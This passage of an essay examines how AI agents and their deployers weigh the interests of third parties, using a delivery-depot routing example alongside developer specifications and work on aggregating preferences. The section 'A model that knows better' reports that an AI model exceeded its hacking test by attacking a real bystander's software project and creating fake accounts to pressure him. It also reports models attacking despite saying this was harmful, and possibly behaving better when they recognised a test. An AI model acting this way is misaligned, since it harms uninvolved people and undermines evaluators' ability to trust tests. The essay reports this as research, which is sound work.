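
### What developers write about third parties

A language model has no single formula into which an engineer could insert w. Developers instead describe in ordinary language how they want the model to behave, and use that description in training. Two of the best known are Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and the Model Spec from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

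*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026) distinguishes principals, whose instructions Claude should give weight to, from third parties, whose interests it should give weight to even though it doesn't work for them. The principals are Anthropic, the businesses that build products on Claude, and users. If Claude negotiates on someone's behalf, it should be honest and considerate to the other side without representing that side's interests. The document compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't break the safety codes that protect other people.

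When a client's wishes conflict with other people's wellbeing, Askell and colleagues mostly want the model to use judgement. It should consider how likely, severe and reversible a harm is, how many people it would affect, how vulnerable they are, and whether they consented. A few hard constraints apply regardless of the benefit. Askell and colleagues don't publish numerical weights for these factors.

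OpenAI has traditionally put more emphasis on instructions. In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told the model to obey users and developers except in specific categories that require it to refuse or to answer more safely. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that agents that have to fill in details themselves should carefully control real-world side effects.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the newest version of the spec, from 29 October 2026, groups its guidance under five values. Two of them bear on non-users, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions, and care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. OpenAI still calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation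 of its approach. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compares the new version with the old and judges them similar in philosophy and practice. The mention of affected people may therefore change less than it seems to.

Suppose the depot replaced its routing program with an agent built on one of these models and told it to plan the fastest rounds. Under either document, the agent should care about a serious danger to children on Mill Lane if it knew about it. It is much less clear what it should do about 80 ordinary vans a day. Each trip is legal, the harm to each person is modest, and the depot has an obvious business reason. The usual starting point for oversight, that an agent should do nothing that would be illegal for its user, wouldn't help either. *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (Gabriel, Keeling, Manzini and colleagues, 2025) suggests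 this rule, but adds that the law is sometimes silent and that agents should also be aligned with the norms of society.

A resident could email the depot's agent and ask it to avoid Mill Lane. Under Anthropic's constitution, the agent should treat an instruction in an email as information rather than a command. This is sensible, because otherwise any stranger could redirect the vans, but it leaves the agent and the depot to decide how much residents' interests count.

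In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) point out that a human agent owes loyalty to the client, and that agency law also lets the other party to a deal learn who the client is. That party can then decide whether to do business and knows whom to hold liable. Riedl and Desai argue that computer scientists have neglected this disclosure rule. The rule suggests a more modest aim for many AI assistants, which could stay loyal to their users, within limits, as long as outsiders can always find out whom an assistant is working for.

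### Whose values a model learns

Developers also train models on people's judgements. In the most common method, raters compare two answers and choose the better one, a second program learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the model to produce answers that score well. The developer chooses the raters, and that choice alone can determine the result.

Suppose 90% of the depot's customers prefer earlier parcels to quieter streets, and 90% of residents of the busiest streets prefer the opposite. Even if nobody changes their mind, the result of a vote depends on how many people from each group take part. A group of 90 customers and 10 residents would choose earlier parcels by 82 votes to 18, a group with 50 of each would tie, and a group of 10 customers and 90 residents would choose quieter streets by 82 to 18.

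Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) that developers should openly treat combining people's feedback as a problem of collective choice. Economists and political theorists have studied for decades how to combine conflicting preferences, and developers face the same questions about who takes part, what to ask them, and how to turn the answers into one decision. A developer who pools all the ratings is also making these choices, perhaps without noticing.

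In an early attempt to consult the public, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans in 2023 to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. About half of the resulting constitution overlapped with the one Anthropic was using at the time. A small model trained on the public version did about as well on language and maths tests as one trained on Anthropic's version, and showed less bias on a standard test of social stereotypes. Anthropic later added one principle from the project, on respect for disabled people, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models.

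OpenAI published a similar exercise in August 2025. It asked more than 1,000 people from various countries to judge possible answers to difficult prompts, and compared their views with its Model Spec. The participants agreed with the Spec in most cases. Where they disagreed, OpenAI adopted some changes to the Spec and declined or postponed others.

A sample of the public includes people who never use chatbots, so both exercises represented non-users better than users' in-app ratings do. But both companies kept the final decision, which puts the exercises on the consultation rung of Arnstein's ladder. The exercises also sampled whole populations. If a deployer's system mainly affects one street, a national sample of 1,000 people will probably include nobody who lives there.

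Newer work deals with how to combine raters' judgments. Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues showed in 2024 that when raters disagree for reasons the developer can't see, the standard method in effect ranks answers by the Borda rule, the voting rule that the Pittsburgh charity chose deliberately. Paul Gölz and colleagues proved in *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) that standard training on such comparisons can produce a model that gives people far less benefit on average than the best one available. Part of the trouble, which careful recruitment of raters doesn't solve, is that a comparison shows which answer someone prefers but very little about how much it matters to them.

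### A model that knows better

Even a well-chosen set of values may not control what a model does. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, was testing how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could hack a simulated network. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the test and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept the code. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. The maintainer was a bystander to a task the model was doing for somebody else.

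*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institute's researchers then replayed the situation in simulations, adding more and more evidence that the target was a real, unrelated person. As the evidence grew, Mythos 5 more often answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm someone real and was outside its task. But when the researchers let it continue working, it kept attacking just as often. Six of the seven models they tested frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that this would cause real harm.

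When the models attacked, they explicitly reasoned about the harm in only 11% to 57% of runs, depending on the model. Mythos 5 also frequently gave bad reasons for concluding that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5's training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they couldn't confirm this without details of how Anthropic had trained it.

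These were hacking tests with some of the usual safeguards switched off, so the rates don't apply to an agent that books meeting rooms. Unsanctioned actions also occurred in only nine of the institute's 43 original runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A newer model, Opus 5.5, did much better in the simulations, though the researchers think this may be partly because it more often recognised that it was being tested.

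Asking a model how it would treat outsiders is therefore a poor test for deployers to use. The depot's managers should give a routing agent a long, realistic task in a simulation, include an easy way to save time that would harm the residents, and look at the routes it plans. They should also restrict the agent's permissions so that it can't schedule vans on Mill Lane before 7 am, whatever it concludes about the residents.

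### When nobody knows what people want

The depot can ask residents what they want, but it can't ask everyone who might walk past a van. Averaging over likely preferences, as *Be Considerate* does, is reasonable for passers-by, but it doesn't justify guessing what people want when the deployer could ask them. Suppose the managers assume that residents want all the vans gone by 7:30. Parents who leave at eight may agree, but a nurse who gets home at six will not. Averaging their preferences could lead to vans at 7:15, which suits neither.

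An average or a total can also hide the people with the most at stake. Forty units of disturbance on one street and ten on each of four streets add up to the same total, so a weight on the total treats them as equal. If the program squared each street's figure before adding, the single street would count as 1,600 and the four streets together as 400, so the program would tend to spread the vans out. That is fairer in one way, but it sends traffic to three more streets. The panel has to discuss whether people there should take a share, because it can't settle that with a formula.

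People who know that their answers set the weight have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose five panel members honestly favour weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The average and the median (the middle value) are both 0.4. If the member who favours 0.6 asks for 10 instead, the average jumps to 2.28 but the median stays at 0.4, so exaggerating gains that member nothing. However, the median would also stay the same if that member asked for a high weight because her son has severe asthma. The panel could use the median for ordinary disturbance and deal with serious health risks separately, requiring evidence and setting a cap.

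The depot's managers could exaggerate too. Only they know how long the routes take, so they could overstate how much longer the quieter one is. An independent engineer should therefore check the travel times as well as the noise.

### People who don't live there yet

A family that moves to Mill Lane in 2030 can't join a panel in 2026, and neither can a child who hasn't been born. Many training methods also make later effects count for less. Yang and colleagues count each step 0.99 times as much as the one before, so the last step in their 50-step episodes still counts for about 61% as much as the first. If a program applied the same factor to every day, harm a year from now would count for less than 3% as much as the same harm today. An engineer might choose 0.99 to make training more stable, without meaning to take a position on what people owe the future.

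Today's residents are imperfect representatives of later ones. They might each accept €50 a year to let the vans use their street permanently, and then move away. Any agreement should therefore expire, perhaps after two years, so that whoever lives there then can renegotiate it. For lasting damage, such as pollution that stays in the soil, a cap is safer than a weight or a payment because present residents can't trade the cap away.

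### Why residents still need a right to object

Suppose the managers get everything right. They set w at 0.5 with the panel, count early passes properly, and cap each street's total. The residents of Mill Lane would be much better off, but they would still need a way to complain.

But the managers could lower w to 0.3 one evening, and the van would be back on Route A the next morning. Nobody outside the depot would know why. Pettit would say that these residents are in Nora's position, because their quiet street depends on the managers' continuing goodwill. The managers can partly reduce this dependence by publishing every change to the weight, the cap and the definition of disturbance, and by giving the panel time to object before a change takes effect.

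A formula also can't include an effect that nobody has thought of. If the vans' reversing alarms distress an autistic boy at number 14, the program will report low disturbance on his street, and the managers will learn that this is wrong only if his parents have someone to tell. Other residents may understand the formula and still object to a company deciding by formula how their street is used, and raising w doesn't address that objection.

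The right to object would be weak on its own, too, because nobody can object to 15,000 rounds a year. The panel could connect the two by asking for one test before each meeting. An engineer would run the program twice on last month's deliveries, once with the agreed weight and once with w set to zero. If the routes are the same both times, the weight isn't helping the residents, and the panel can ask for a higher one.
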